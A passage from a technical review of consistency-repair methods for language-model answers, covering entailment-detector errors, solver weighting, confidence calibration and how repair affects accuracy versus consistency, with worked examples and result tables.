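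It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the negation, because the experiment has no comparison that uses the same four or five calls to repeat the original question. The two cases that Huang and colleagues describe in detail don't settle this either. In one, the single-call baseline wrongly labelled "The Picuris Mountains are in Texas" false, while CGD-PD correctly labelled it "unknown" without help from the negation. In the other, the negation supplied the correct label.

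The consistency guarantee is also weak. CGD-PD returns only the label for *H*, and any label for *H* is consistent with some label for ¬*H*. If a user later asks about ¬*H*, the method starts again, with a double negation as the second question, and could return an incompatible answer. GPT-5.4 had trouble with nested negations in Gu and Chen's tests.

In a later version, *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang and colleagues call the results a controlled proof of concept that doesn't show that the method is robust beyond this formal benchmark. The tests also barred the models from writing out their reasoning, so the method may help less when they can.

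### Other tests of answers across questions

Several other benchmarks compare answers that a model gives separately. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* counts cases where a model accepts the premises but denies a conclusion that follows from them. The Z3 solver certified the labels of all 3,200 question sets. Seven models failed in 17% to 58% of cases, depending on the depth and structure of the reasoning. Repeating the earlier premises in the prompt, combined with another simple measure, reduced GPT-4's violation rate from 18.7% to 9.1%.

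*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tests repair with an entailment model instead of formal proof. Across 17 models, the repair raised set-level consistency by an average of 6.6 points and accuracy by 2.8. GPT-4.1, the best of the 18 models tested before repair, was consistent on only 46.7% of sets despite an accuracy of 83.0%. Ordinary errors could explain nearly all of this gap if the benchmark counts a set as consistent only when all its answers are correct. Sets averaged 3.9 questions, and a model that got each question right independently 83% of the time would get every answer in a set right only about 49% of the time.

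How often a model's answers contradict each other also depends on the settings used to collect them. Subramaniam, in *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, asked four models 120 pairs of related questions. Contradictions were about twice as common when the system prompt or the reasoning instructions differed between the two questions. A repair system can avoid these extra contradictions by using the same settings for every question.

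### Where formal checking is possible

Formal checking needs explicitly stated premises. A solver can easily apply the company rule that orders above 500 euros need approval, which ConCoRD couldn't apply to order 17. When the solver has the rule and the order's amount as formulas, adding the answer that order 17 needs no approval makes the set of formulas unsatisfiable.

*Time as Structure* (Zhyrko, Verberne and Han, 2026) applies this approach to a realistic task, calculating legal deadlines. A program extracts the dates and the rule from the documents, then calculates the deadline in code. The main test used 427 cases, made by moving the date of a dismissal in tribunal judgments. On cases that both methods answered, the program was right in 90.2% and a model asked directly was right in 61.2%. But the program abstained in a third of all cases, and if abstentions count as errors, it scored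 60.4% and the model 64.6%. In a separate test on real rulings, three GPT models gave 21 responses in total, and in 6 of them the verdict contradicted the model's own working, each time by declaring a late claim timely.

Medical researchers also use fixed rules when they rate the risk of bias in a clinical trial. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) applies those rules to a model's detailed answers and checks whether the resulting rating matches the one the model gives directly. A mismatch reveals an inconsistency even if nobody knows the correct rating.

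The premises must also specify how to treat missing information. If a hospital's access list doesn't mention a nurse, she may have no access, or the list may be incomplete. *ClosureBench* (2026) presents 320 scenarios under three conventions for unstated facts. In 192 of them, the correct label can change with the convention, although the facts and rules stay the same. A solver that uses the wrong convention would replace correct answers with wrong ones.

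The logic must also be decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes with a correct verdict. Propositional logic and linear arithmetic over whole numbers are decidable, but first-order logic, which includes statements about "all" and "some", is not in general. Salla and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their policy cases to a finite list of people and objects, so "Every manager can approve orders" becomes one statement for each manager. Even decidable problems can take too long to solve, so their solver stops after 30 seconds and the answer becomes UNKNOWN.

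Open questions about the world rarely meet these conditions. Nobody has written down all the premises needed to decide what is true of sparrows, and many useful generalisations have exceptions. "Birds can fly", for example, is false of penguins. A confident answer about an exception can survive a conflict with a soft rule but not with a hard premise.

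## What happens when relations are detected wrongly

A solver enforces a wrong relation just as it enforces a right one. Suppose a model correctly answers that sparrows eat seeds (0.80) and that sparrows eat insects (0.70), but the entailment model wrongly labels these statements contradictory, with a weight of 0.90. The solver then changes the second answer to false, because that carries the smallest penalty, and so introduces an error into answers that were consistent and correct.

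Missing a relation may leave the model's answers unchanged, but like inventing one, it can also make the solver flip a correct answer. This can happen when the system finds other relations involving the same statements. In the pine example, the rule that trees are plants led the solver to deny that a pine is a vertebrate. If the detector had found that plants and vertebrates exclude each other but missed the rule about trees, the solver would have denied that a pine is a plant.

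An error can also occur before the system looks for relations. Suppose a model correctly answers "Argentina" when asked who beat France in the 2022 World Cup final, but the conversion step produces "France beat Argentina in the 2022 World Cup final". Even if the entailment model then labeled every pair of sentences correctly, the solver would count the model's other correct answers about the match as evidence against this one.

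### Why false relations can outnumber true ones

Thirty statements form 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs, most of them unrelated. Suppose 2% of the pairs, about 17, are related. If a detector finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, it reports about 16 true relations and 26 false ones. Most of the relations it reports are wrong, even though it labels 97% of all pairs correctly.

Benchmark scores can hide this problem. The entailment model in *Maieutic Prompting* scores 90.2% on MNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs with roughly equal shares of entailment, contradiction and neutral. If it also mislabelled 10% of the unrelated pairs here, it would produce about 85 false relations. The real number would probably be lower, because MNLI's neutral sentences were written for a particular premise, while many pairs in a batch have little in common.

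In larger batches, a larger share of the reported relations are false if each statement has the same number of real relations as in a smaller batch. For an average BeliefBank entity, which has 22,000 ordered pairs, the same detector would report about 78 true relations and about 660 false ones.

The solver has to act only on relations that the answers break, so most false relations do no harm. However, the answers also satisfy most of the true relations. Suppose all the relations among the thirty statements are entailments, the model answers yes to 40% of the statements, and its consistency is 85%. The model then answers yes to the premise of about six of the 16 true relations, and its answers break one of those six. If the false relations are random, the answers break 24% of them (0.40 × 0.60), or about six. The solver would then have about six false contradictions to resolve for one real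 one. This ratio is only a rough guide, because real errors probably aren't random. A detector is more likely to make mistakes on statements with related meanings.

A confidence threshold removes relations that the detector scores below it. The table shows the effect on the thirty statements, using invented rates.

| Threshold | True relations found | Unrelated pairs flagged | True relations kept | False relations kept | Share of kept relations that are true |
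|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3% | 16 | 26 | 38% |
| Medium | 80% | 1% | 14 | 9 | 62% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 92% |

The high threshold discards about a third of the true relations but nearly all the false ones. On the BeliefBank questions, Mitchell and colleagues found that ConCoRD worked best with thresholds of 0.855 for Macaw-Large and 0.873 for Macaw-3B. The best thresholds were about 0.8 for questions about images and between 0.41 and 0.54 for Natural Questions. Lower thresholds make sense for Natural Questions because the system compared only four candidate answers with a sentence known to be relevant, so unrelated pairs were much less of a problem. But after some initial trials, Mitchell and colleagues limited the search on that dataset to thresholds of at most 0.6.

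A threshold helps only if wrong relations tend to have lower confidence than right ones. *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* analyses a failure in which the most probable links for the correct completion were four contradictions with weights of 91 to 98 and one entailment with a weight of 57. A threshold of 60 would have removed the entailment, the only link supporting that completion, and kept all four contradictions.

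### Changing or removing the detector

Mitchell and colleagues ran ConCoRD with three entailment models trained on the datasets MNLI and ANLI. ANLI's writers tried to fool strong models. The table gives F1 for BeliefBank and Natural Questions and accuracy for ConVQA, the set of questions about images.

| Entailment model | BeliefBank | ConVQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw answers) | 0.855 | 0.656 | 0.332 |
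| ALBERT-XXL, ANLI | 0.892 | 0.689 | 0.351 |
| RoBERTa-Large, ANLI | 0.931 | 0.706 | 0.344 |
| RoBERTa-Large, MNLI | 0.918 | 0.706 | 0.346 |

On BeliefBank, the gain with ALBERT was 3.7 points, about half the 7.6 points with the better RoBERTa model, but ALBERT did best on Natural Questions. Mitchell and colleagues say it isn't obvious what makes an entailment model suit a particular problem. Unfamiliar sentences may partly explain why the results vary. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which BERT's accuracy at judging entailment fell significantly on pairs that differed from its training data.

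Labelled examples help in choosing a detector, but they do not always identify the best one. For ViLT, one of the image models, the RoBERTa model trained on MNLI performed best on the validation questions and gave an accuracy of 0.804 on the test questions. The version trained on ANLI would have given 0.814.

Without its entailment model, maieutic prompting falls from 72.5% to 65.6% on Com2Sense, which removes nearly two thirds of its lead over generated knowledge prompting. Some of the drop probably comes from missing relations rather than wrong ones, because the likelihood-based links can't connect different branches of the tree.

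Missing rules were also common in REFLEX. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 random EntailmentBank questions that the system had answered wrongly and identified five main causes:

| Cause | Approximate share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | 30% | The system concluded that a person can't survive the loss of a lung, because it had no rule that one lung is enough |
| False belief that survived | 30% | It accepted that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water |
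| Bad rule | 10% | "Some animals catch their prey with trickery" and "a spider is a kind of animal" implied that spiders do so |
| Ambiguous statement | 10% | It rejected glaciers as a source that could "always" provide fresh water, because glaciers won't always exist |
| Several valid answers | 10% | Both oxygen and water can fill a beach ball |

According to the paper, the categories overlap and therefore add up to more than 100%, but these figures add up to only 90%.

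Missing rules were three times as common as bad ones. REFLEX's penalty formula probably contributes to this, because it gives rules almost no weight unless the model accepts them with high confidence. Kassner and colleagues describe the missing rules as ones the base model never generates, and the formula can't supply those. The sample contains only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often bad rules appeared in graphs that still led to the right answer. It also doesn't separate errors the repair created from errors it failed to correct.

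### When the statement doesn't match the answer

ConCoRD's converter, the network that turns questions and answers into statements, scored 0.628 on its validation data. The score compares the wording of each statement with that of a reference, so harmless differences also lower it, and the result doesn't mean that 37% of the answers were misstated. In one example, the converter wrote that Kuhn viewed the history of science as "a competing paradigm or conceptual system" where the reference has the plural.

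The score may still overstate the converter's accuracy on open questions. About 6,000 of the 16,000 validation examples came from BeliefBank, whose questions follow simple templates, and the converter had trained on similar ones. If the score counts whole statements and the converter got nearly all the BeliefBank ones right, it matched only about 40% of the rest. Mitchell and colleagues don't report how many of the mismatches changed the meaning.

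The same problem arises when formal methods translate answers into formulas. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, two annotators checked a sample of these translations and judged 91% to 95% correct, depending on the domain. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample size is 25 cases per domain in the text but 40 in the table.

If 93% of translations are correct and errors are independent, all five formulas in a bundle would be correct about 70% of the time. The real share should be somewhat higher, because an answer of UNKNOWN needs no formula. A wrong formula matters more here than in ConCoRD because the constraints are hard, so strong evidence elsewhere can't outweigh it.

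The paper reports eight failures. Four formulas contained variables that didn't belong, three omitted part of the meaning, and one was unclear about whether the statement was true or false. According to the paper, the system answered UNKNOWN in all eight cases, which kept it from wrongly judging a set consistent. That safeguard isn't reliable in general. A stray variable may cause an error that the program can catch, but a formula that omits a condition can still be valid input, and the solver accepts it if it doesn't conflict with anything.

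### Why inferred relations beat written rules

ConCoRD did better with relations predicted by an entailment model than with BeliefBank's hand-written rules, which is odd if accurate relations matter so much. The table compares the two.

| Base model | F1, written rules | F1, inferred relations | Consistency, written rules | Consistency, inferred relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | 0.862 | 0.914 | 0.934 | 0.920 |
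| Macaw-3B | 0.905 | 0.931 | 0.936 | 0.947 |

For Macaw-3B, enforcing the inferred relations satisfied the written rules better than enforcing the written rules themselves. This is possible because the constraints are soft.

Mitchell and colleagues call the F1 result surprising and suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better here than rigidly following connections specified in advance. A written rule applies to every animal in the same way, but the entailment model's input includes the animal's name. The model can therefore give a high probability to the step from "a sparrow is a bird" to "a sparrow can fly" and a low one to the same step for a penguin.

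Exceptions probably don't explain the whole difference, because most of the answer key comes from the same written rules and may repeat their errors.

Wider coverage is another possible explanation. The entailment model compares every pair of statements, so it can connect "a sparrow has feathers" to "a sparrow has a beak" even if the written rules only connect each of them to "a sparrow is a bird". Each answer then has more evidence for or against it. The entailment model also adds information about animals from its own training.

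The written rules may also have worked badly because of how the experiment represented them. BeliefBank's backward rules list several alternative categories for each property, but Mitchell and colleagues describe each rule as a link from one property to a single other property. If they split the backward rules into such links, the solver would have received false rules such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog". They don't say how they handled the backward rules, or whether they retuned ConCoRD's settings for the written rules.

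Keeping only the inferred relations that match a written forward rule would test these explanations. If F1 stayed near 0.914, wider coverage couldn't be the main reason for the gain. Mitchell and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Generic sentences and quantifiers

"Birds fly" is a generic sentence, which states a regularity that allows exceptions. *Know your exceptions* (2024) points out that generics also don't specify how many individuals fit the regularity. *Penguins Don't Fly* (2022) lists four ways to make "birds can fly" universal: all birds can fly, only birds can fly, birds can fly in all ways, and birds can only fly. All four are false, although most people would accept "birds can fly".

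If an entailment model labels "X is a bird" as entailing "X can fly", the solver gets the clause "X is not a bird or X can fly", which means that all birds can fly. The solver may then conclude that penguins can fly or that they aren't birds. Labeling the pair neutral isn't a good choice either, because the solver then loses useful evidence about sparrows and robins.

Lowering the weight of the clause doesn't fully solve the problem. A weight of 0.80 applies equally to a sparrow and a penguin, even though the generalisation is reliable for one and wrong for the other. ConCoRD can assign a different weight to each animal, but that helps only if the entailment model already accounts for the exceptions.

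A system could at least check how the base model interprets a generic sentence, using the test from *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024). The model judges whether "Birds fly" is true, then judges it again after reading "Penguins don't fly". A model that interprets the sentence as "all birds fly" should change its answer, while one that allows exceptions should keep it. The test also tries "Owls fly" and an unrelated sentence about hoes, since a model might change its answer just because the prompt is longer. If the model allows exceptions, its "yes" to "Birds fly" doesn't justify a hard rule.

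Quantifiers such as "all" and "some" would remove much of this ambiguity, but generated statements often lack them. In REFLEX's rule about spiders, a statement about "some animals" implies nothing about spiders in particular. The conclusion, "spiders catch their prey with trickery", could mean some spiders or all of them.

Many current models reason well when the quantifiers are explicit. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, arguments in which two premises are meant to establish a conclusion. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. The best models' verdicts matched the conclusion's believability only about as often as chance. This is a good sign for detecting relations, because a believable conclusion may not follow from the premises.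 But explicit quantifiers don't guarantee reliable answers, since GPT-5.4 did poorly at high reasoning effort in Gu and Chen's tests.

### Current language models as detectors

Large language models have not clearly outperformed small entailment models on standard tests. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) compared eight large models with RoBERTa models trained for the task. The table shows some of the results as percent accuracy.

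| Model | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8 | 77.9 |

On MNLI, most of the large models did worse than RoBERTa or only slightly better. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) cites 91.1% for DeBERTa Large, another small model, higher than any result in the table. On the harder ANLI pairs, Qwen and Grok were about 20 points more accurate than RoBERTa. The large models' prompts included no training examples, and each task used only one wording, so better prompts might raise their scores. Grok's results cover only the first 400 items of each task.

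MNLI scores also overstate how well a model compares sentences, because many items contain clues to the label. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence got 54.3% right, compared with 33% by chance. Words such as "not" are a strong clue to contradiction, because the people who wrote MNLI's contradictions often used them. An entailment model that has learned this pattern might predict a contradiction between "a sparrow is a bird" and "a sparrow is not a fish". ConCoRD partly avoids the problem on yes/no questions by always writing the positive statement, but maieutic trees can contain many negated sentences.

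Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested the large models on 148 new items written without the best-known clues. Accuracy was between 93% and 98%, so they can judge entailment without those clues. But the item writers wrote one sentence per label for each premise, and the final set kept only items on which the annotators agreed with the intended label, so the result doesn't show how many false relations the models would report among hundreds of mostly unrelated pairs.

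Unrelated pairs may be a weak point. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested ten models on sentences about category theory. Most recognised over 90% of contradictions but did worse on unrelated pairs. Claude 3 did best on these, labelling 84.9% correctly, while Llama-3 labelled only 48% correctly and called 35% of them contradictions. At Claude 3's error rate, the 853 unrelated pairs in the earlier example would produce about 129 false relations. These models are older and the subject is difficult, so the rate for newer models on everyday statements should be lower.

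Reasoning models seem much better at detecting that a whole set of statements is contradictory. Lin and colleagues gave models 380 contradictory sets of statements about the positions of fictional places and asked them either to infer a relation or to point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o detected 15% of the contradictions, DeepSeek-R1 58% and o4-mini 99%. The test included no consistent sets, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The QXR system built by He and colleagues relies on such judgments, which they warn can vary with the format of the prompt and get worse as more claims interact.

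Small models are still used for related tasks. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) uses a DeBERTa model trained on 33 datasets to evaluate language models' answers. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses a smaller DeBERTa model to compare each scientific claim with five retrieved sentences. QXR and REFLEX use larger language models to judge whether statements are consistent with each other. None of these studies tests a current large model as a replacement for ConCoRD's entailment model.

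Checking every pair for one BeliefBank entity with a large model would take about 22,000 calls, which is one reason to keep the small models. A system could use a small model to flag possible relations and a large one to check only those. In the example with thirty statements, that would reduce the large model's calls from 870 to 42. If the large model confirmed 95% of the true relations and 15% of the false ones, about 15 true relations and four false ones would remain. This assumes that the two models make different mistakes, which may not be true if both rely on the same clues.

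## How much to trust the answers and how much the relations

When an answer breaks a relation, either one could be wrong. A weighted method compares their weights to decide which to override, but those weights often come from different sources. In ConCoRD, the base model supplies the confidence in an answer and the entailment model supplies the confidence in a relation. A 0.90 from one model may be more reliable than a 0.90 from the other, so the system needs a way to balance the two confidences.

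### ConCoRD's two settings

ConCoRD sets this balance with β (beta), a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies the logarithmic weight of every answer by β and that of every relation by 1 − β:

$$\text{total} = \beta \sum_{\text{accepted candidates}} \ln\frac{p}{1-p} \;+\; (1-\beta) \sum_{\text{broken relations}} \ln(1-q)$$

At β = 1, the relations have no effect and the system returns the raw answers. At β = 0, only the relations affect the solution. At β = 0.5, all the weights shrink by half, so the solution is the same as without β.

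In ConCoRD's version of the sparrow example, the "no" answer about feet has a confidence of 0.60, and the relation between being a bird and having feet has a probability of 0.90. Keeping the "no" adds 0.41β to the total but breaks the relation, which subtracts 2.30(1 − β).

| β | Gain from keeping the "no" | Penalty for breaking the relation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.15 | The sparrow has feet |
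| 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.46 | The sparrow has feet |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.23 | The contradiction stays |

The two amounts are equal at β ≈ 0.85. The solver repairs the contradiction when β is below that value and leaves it in place when β is above it. If the relation had a probability of 0.80, the threshold would be β ≈ 0.80.

The second setting, λ (lambda), is the confidence threshold below which ConCoRD discards a relation. If λ were 0.85, ConCoRD would discard a relation with a probability of 0.80, and its answer would be that the sparrow has no feet, whatever the value of β.

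Mitchell and colleagues used an automated search to tune β and λ together. For each β, the last column below gives the highest confidence in a yes/no answer at which one relation with a probability of 0.90 could still reverse it.

| Base model | Questions | β | λ | Highest confidence reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-3B | Animals and plants | 0.804 | 0.873 | 0.64 |
| Macaw-Large | Animals and plants | 0.753 | 0.855 | 0.68 |
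| ViLT | Images | 0.395 | 0.772 | 0.97 |
| LXMERT | Images | 0.208 | 0.805 | 0.9998 |
| T5-Small | Natural Questions | 0.112 | 0.540 | Above 0.9999 |
| T5-Large | Natural Questions | 0.081 | 0.413 | Above 0.9999 |
| T5-3B | Natural Questions | 0.072 | 0.413 | Above 0.9999 |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the best settings vary because some statements are harder for the entailment model to compare. The number of relations probably matters too. On Natural Questions, where only one sentence is added, it makes sense to trust that sentence over the model's guess. A statement about an animal has relations to many others, and a high β keeps those relations from overwhelming the model's answer.

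The value of β also depends on how extreme the base model's confidences are. If a model gives 0.99 to both right and wrong answers, a low β reduces the effect of those extreme confidences. So a β of 0.07 for T5-3B doesn't mean that its answers should get 7% of the trust. For Macaw and for the image models, the more accurate model of each pair got the higher β, but among the T5 models, the largest got the lowest.

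β matters more than the threshold λ. In the search with ViLT, almost every λ had some β that raised validation accuracy by 4 points, but some values of β did not work well with any λ. One likely reason is that a relation with low probability already has a small weight, so removing it changes little. The batches in this search had about 12 questions per image. The threshold could matter more on the BeliefBank facts, where each batch has about 22,000 ordered pairs and many weak relations can add up.

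### Why a rat became a cat

In BeliefBank, Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed the answer. Macaw had also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Kassner and colleagues explain that each of these and other answers was weak evidence that a rat is a cat, and together they outweighed a strong constraint that a rat is not a feline.

For example, suppose the model's answers are that a rat is not a cat (0.60) and not a feline (0.90), and a rule of weight 0.80 says that cats are felines. Each property of the rat also has a backward rule of weight 0.30, and "cat" is the only category on that rule's list that the solver could accept at a low penalty. Accepting "cat" reverses one answer (0.60) and breaks the rule about felines (0.80), for a total penalty of 1.40. Rejecting "cat" breaks all the backward rules, for a penalty of 0.30 each.

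| Backward rules | Penalty for "not a cat" | Penalty for "a cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.40 |

With five rules, the rat becomes a cat.

Adding the weights treats each property as separate evidence, but properties often occur together, so the total can be wrong even when each weight is right for its own rule. Suppose the odds that an unknown animal is a cat are 1 to 9, and that each of five properties is twice as common among cats as among other animals. If the properties are independent, they multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, which gives a probability of 78%. But if every animal with a tail also has fur, whiskers, claws and sharp teeth, the last four properties add no information. The odds only double, and the probability is 18%.

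ConCoRD also treats relations as if their errors were independent. If an assignment violates five relations that each have a probability of 0.90, ConCoRD multiplies its score by 0.1⁵, as if there were a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five were wrong. If the entailment model misread the same word in all five pairs, the chance would be closer to 1 in 10. At Macaw-3B's β, one such relation can reverse a yes/no answer with a confidence of up to 0.64, and five can reverse one with a confidence of up to 0.94. Lowering the weight of all relations would reduce this effect, but it would also weaken relations that are independent.

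Kassner and colleagues conclude that the solver is sensitive to the number of constraints and their weights, even after automatic tuning.

### Weights in the other systems

BeliefBank multiplies the model's confidences by a tuned constant, λ, which works more like ConCoRD's β than like ConCoRD's threshold. The two rule weights came from a grid search over combinations of values.

In REFLEX, one model scores both the statements and the rules, but the system gives the rule scores less weight. Under its rescaling formulas, a rule outweighs an equally confident belief only if their raw confidence is above about 0.999. Kassner and colleagues list the values of nine tuned parameters. They also describe a tenth, which reduces the weight of rules at the edge of the graph, but they don't give its value.

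*Maieutic Prompting* doesn't explain why its fixed weight of 1 for entailment clauses worked better than the entailment model's probabilities, or report by how much. The probabilities may have been poor at separating good relations from bad ones, or they may have made the relations too weak compared with the beliefs. For example, a belief weighted 0.92 outweighs a relation weighted 0.85 but not one weighted 1.

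All four systems used labelled examples to choose their settings:

| System and test | Labelled examples used for tuning |
|---|---|
| BeliefBank | 1,072 facts about seven entities |
| ConCoRD, animals and plants | The same 1,072 facts |
| ConCoRD, images | 123,746 questions about 10,000 images |
| ConCoRD, Natural Questions | 1,576 questions |
| REFLEX | EntailmentBank's development questions |
| Maieutic prompting | 402 to 2,544 statements per dataset |

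Mitchell and colleagues say ConCoRD needs only a small validation set, but the one they use for images has 18 times as many questions as the test set. Choosing two numbers and an entailment model probably takes far fewer examples, though the researchers don't test how few would be enough.

### Confidences as weights

Confidences are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.80 are right. Right answers also need higher confidences than wrong ones, because a solver usually reverses the less confident of two conflicting answers. A lower β can largely correct for a model that is overconfident by a similar amount everywhere, but no β can help when the wrong answer has the higher confidence.

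A system can estimate the model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities of the answer's tokens (the words or word pieces the model produces) or ask the model to state a number. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the two aren't interchangeable, since either can be well calibrated when the other is not. Stated confidence is often the only option with commercial models, whose providers may not release token probabilities.

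Token probabilities depend heavily on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and measured its token probability after different prompts, using five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had produced the answer by asking for a guess and a probability. In ConCoRD's formula, a probability of 0.149 would count against the answer and 0.732 would count for it.

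The prompt also changed which answers scored highest. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher token score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt. With stated confidence, the right answer scored higher 70% of the time. Token probabilities therefore seem better than stated confidence for these models, provided the system reads them after the prompt that produced the answer. The prompt mattered much less when the model chose from listed options, as Macaw does with "yes" and "no", although one of the five models remained sensitive to it.

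Stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness when Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves. A correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong one, and strictly more in only about a third of pairs. This is a concern for systems that ask a model to judge statements, though REFLEX and maieutic prompting use the model's scores for "true" and "false" rather than a stated number.

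*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Weights based on these numbers would usually be nearly equal, so the solver would mostly compare repairs by how many answers they change. In the sparrow example, reversing the answer about the bird and reversing the one about feet would be almost equally good.

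Some larger models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and guessing among four options with 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing.

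Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. It scored better than the roughly 0.143 it would have got by stating 82.7% confidence for every question, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, so a recent model's confidence can still be a very poor weight for its answers.

Results on proofs are similarly uneven. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* found that no model was well calibrated overall. At the highest confidence level, however, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.8 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 points for Gemini 3.1.

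### Questions without an answer key

Settings tuned on one kind of question can fail on another. Suppose T5 is asked for Australia's first capital and gives Canberra a probability of 0.60 and Melbourne 0.20. Suppose also that an added sentence contradicts Canberra and entails Melbourne, each with probability 0.90. ConCoRD switches to Melbourne only if β is below about 0.72, so it would correct the answer with the value tuned for T5-3B but keep Canberra with the value tuned for Macaw-3B.

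REFLEX partly tests whether settings carry over. Most of its accuracy gain on the tuning questions disappeared on the test sets, but its consistency gain persisted, at 8.6 points on the tuning questions and between 7.7 and 10.9 on the test sets.

When nobody knows the answers, as with open research questions, developers have to tune β on other questions, which may be easier. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that average stated confidence across 11 models was 88%, while average accuracy was 79%. Overconfidence was greatest on hard questions, and most models were underconfident on easy ones. A β tuned on easy questions could therefore give too much weight to answers on hard ones.

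One of their tests asked models to predict a person's age at death to within a given number of years. On the hardest version, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability of being right was 9.6%. Across the whole test, reasoning models were better calibrated than chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150.

Training a model to state its confidence more accurately doesn't remove the problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests such a method, including a version that takes confidence from agreement among repeated answers. Training reduced the calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those used in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on other questions.

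*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) presents a method for calibrating confidences without labelled answers. A repair system could use such a method to weight its answers, but developers would still have to choose β, λ and the weights of the relations. Without labels, they could at least run the solver at several values of β and treat any answer that changes as uncertain. The answer about the sparrow's feet would stay the same for any β up to about 0.85.

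## When accuracy rises and when only consistency does

A solver can remove every contradiction from a set of answers without reducing the number of errors. Accuracy rises only if the errors cause contradictions and the solver's weights usually favour the right answer in those cases.

### A statement and its negation

Suppose a system asks a model about 100 statements and, separately, about the negation of each. The model gets each question right 80% of the time, and its errors on a statement and its negation are independent. On average, both answers are right in 64 pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 4 (0.2 × 0.2). These 68 pairs are consistent because the model accepts one statement and rejects the other. In the remaining 32 pairs it accepts both or rejects both, so exactly one of the two answers is wrong.

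Changing one answer in each of those 32 pairs makes all 100 consistent. The effect on accuracy depends on which answer changes.

| How the repair chooses | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 68% | 80% |
| By coin toss | 100% | 80% |
| By confidence, which favours the right answer in 75% of clashes | 100% | 88% |
| By confidence, which favours the right answer in 40% of clashes | 100% | 77% |
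| Always correctly | 100% | 96% |

Settling each clash by coin toss corrects 16 answers and spoils 16 others. If the more confident answer is right in 75% of clashes, keeping it corrects 24 answers and spoils 8, a net gain of 16 among 200 answers. Even choosing correctly in every clash can't bring accuracy to 100%, because the 4 pairs in which both answers are wrong don't clash and so go undetected.

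If *a* is the accuracy before repair, *d* the share of pairs that clash and *c* the share of clashes in which the right answer survives, then

$$\text{accuracy after repair} = a + d\left(c - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

This holds whether or not the errors are independent. If the model is wrong about a negation exactly when it is wrong about the original statement, *d* is zero. All 100 pairs are then consistent, although 20 are wrong. For example, the model may accept "a spider is an insect" and reject "a spider is not an insect".

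### The results side by side

The table shows one main result for each system, in percent, before and after repair.

| System and test | Base model | Consistency | Accuracy or F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | Macaw-Large | 72.5 → 96.0 | F1 69.3 → 85.8 |
| ConCoRD, animals and plants | Macaw-3B | 87.1 → 94.7 | F1 85.5 → 93.1 |
| ConCoRD, images | LXMERT | No separate measure | 65.6 → 70.6 |
| ConCoRD, Natural Questions | T5-3B | No separate measure | F1 33.2 → 35.1 |
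| Maieutic prompting, Com2Sense | GPT-3 | No separate measure | 58.1 → 72.5 |
| REFLEX, EntailmentBank | Entailer | 87.0 → 96.1 | 79.4 → 79.9 |
| Solver repair, case files | DeepSeek-R1 | 56 → 94 | 80 → 85 |
| CGD-PD, FOLIO | GPT-5.2 | No separate measure | 63.7 → 68.1 |

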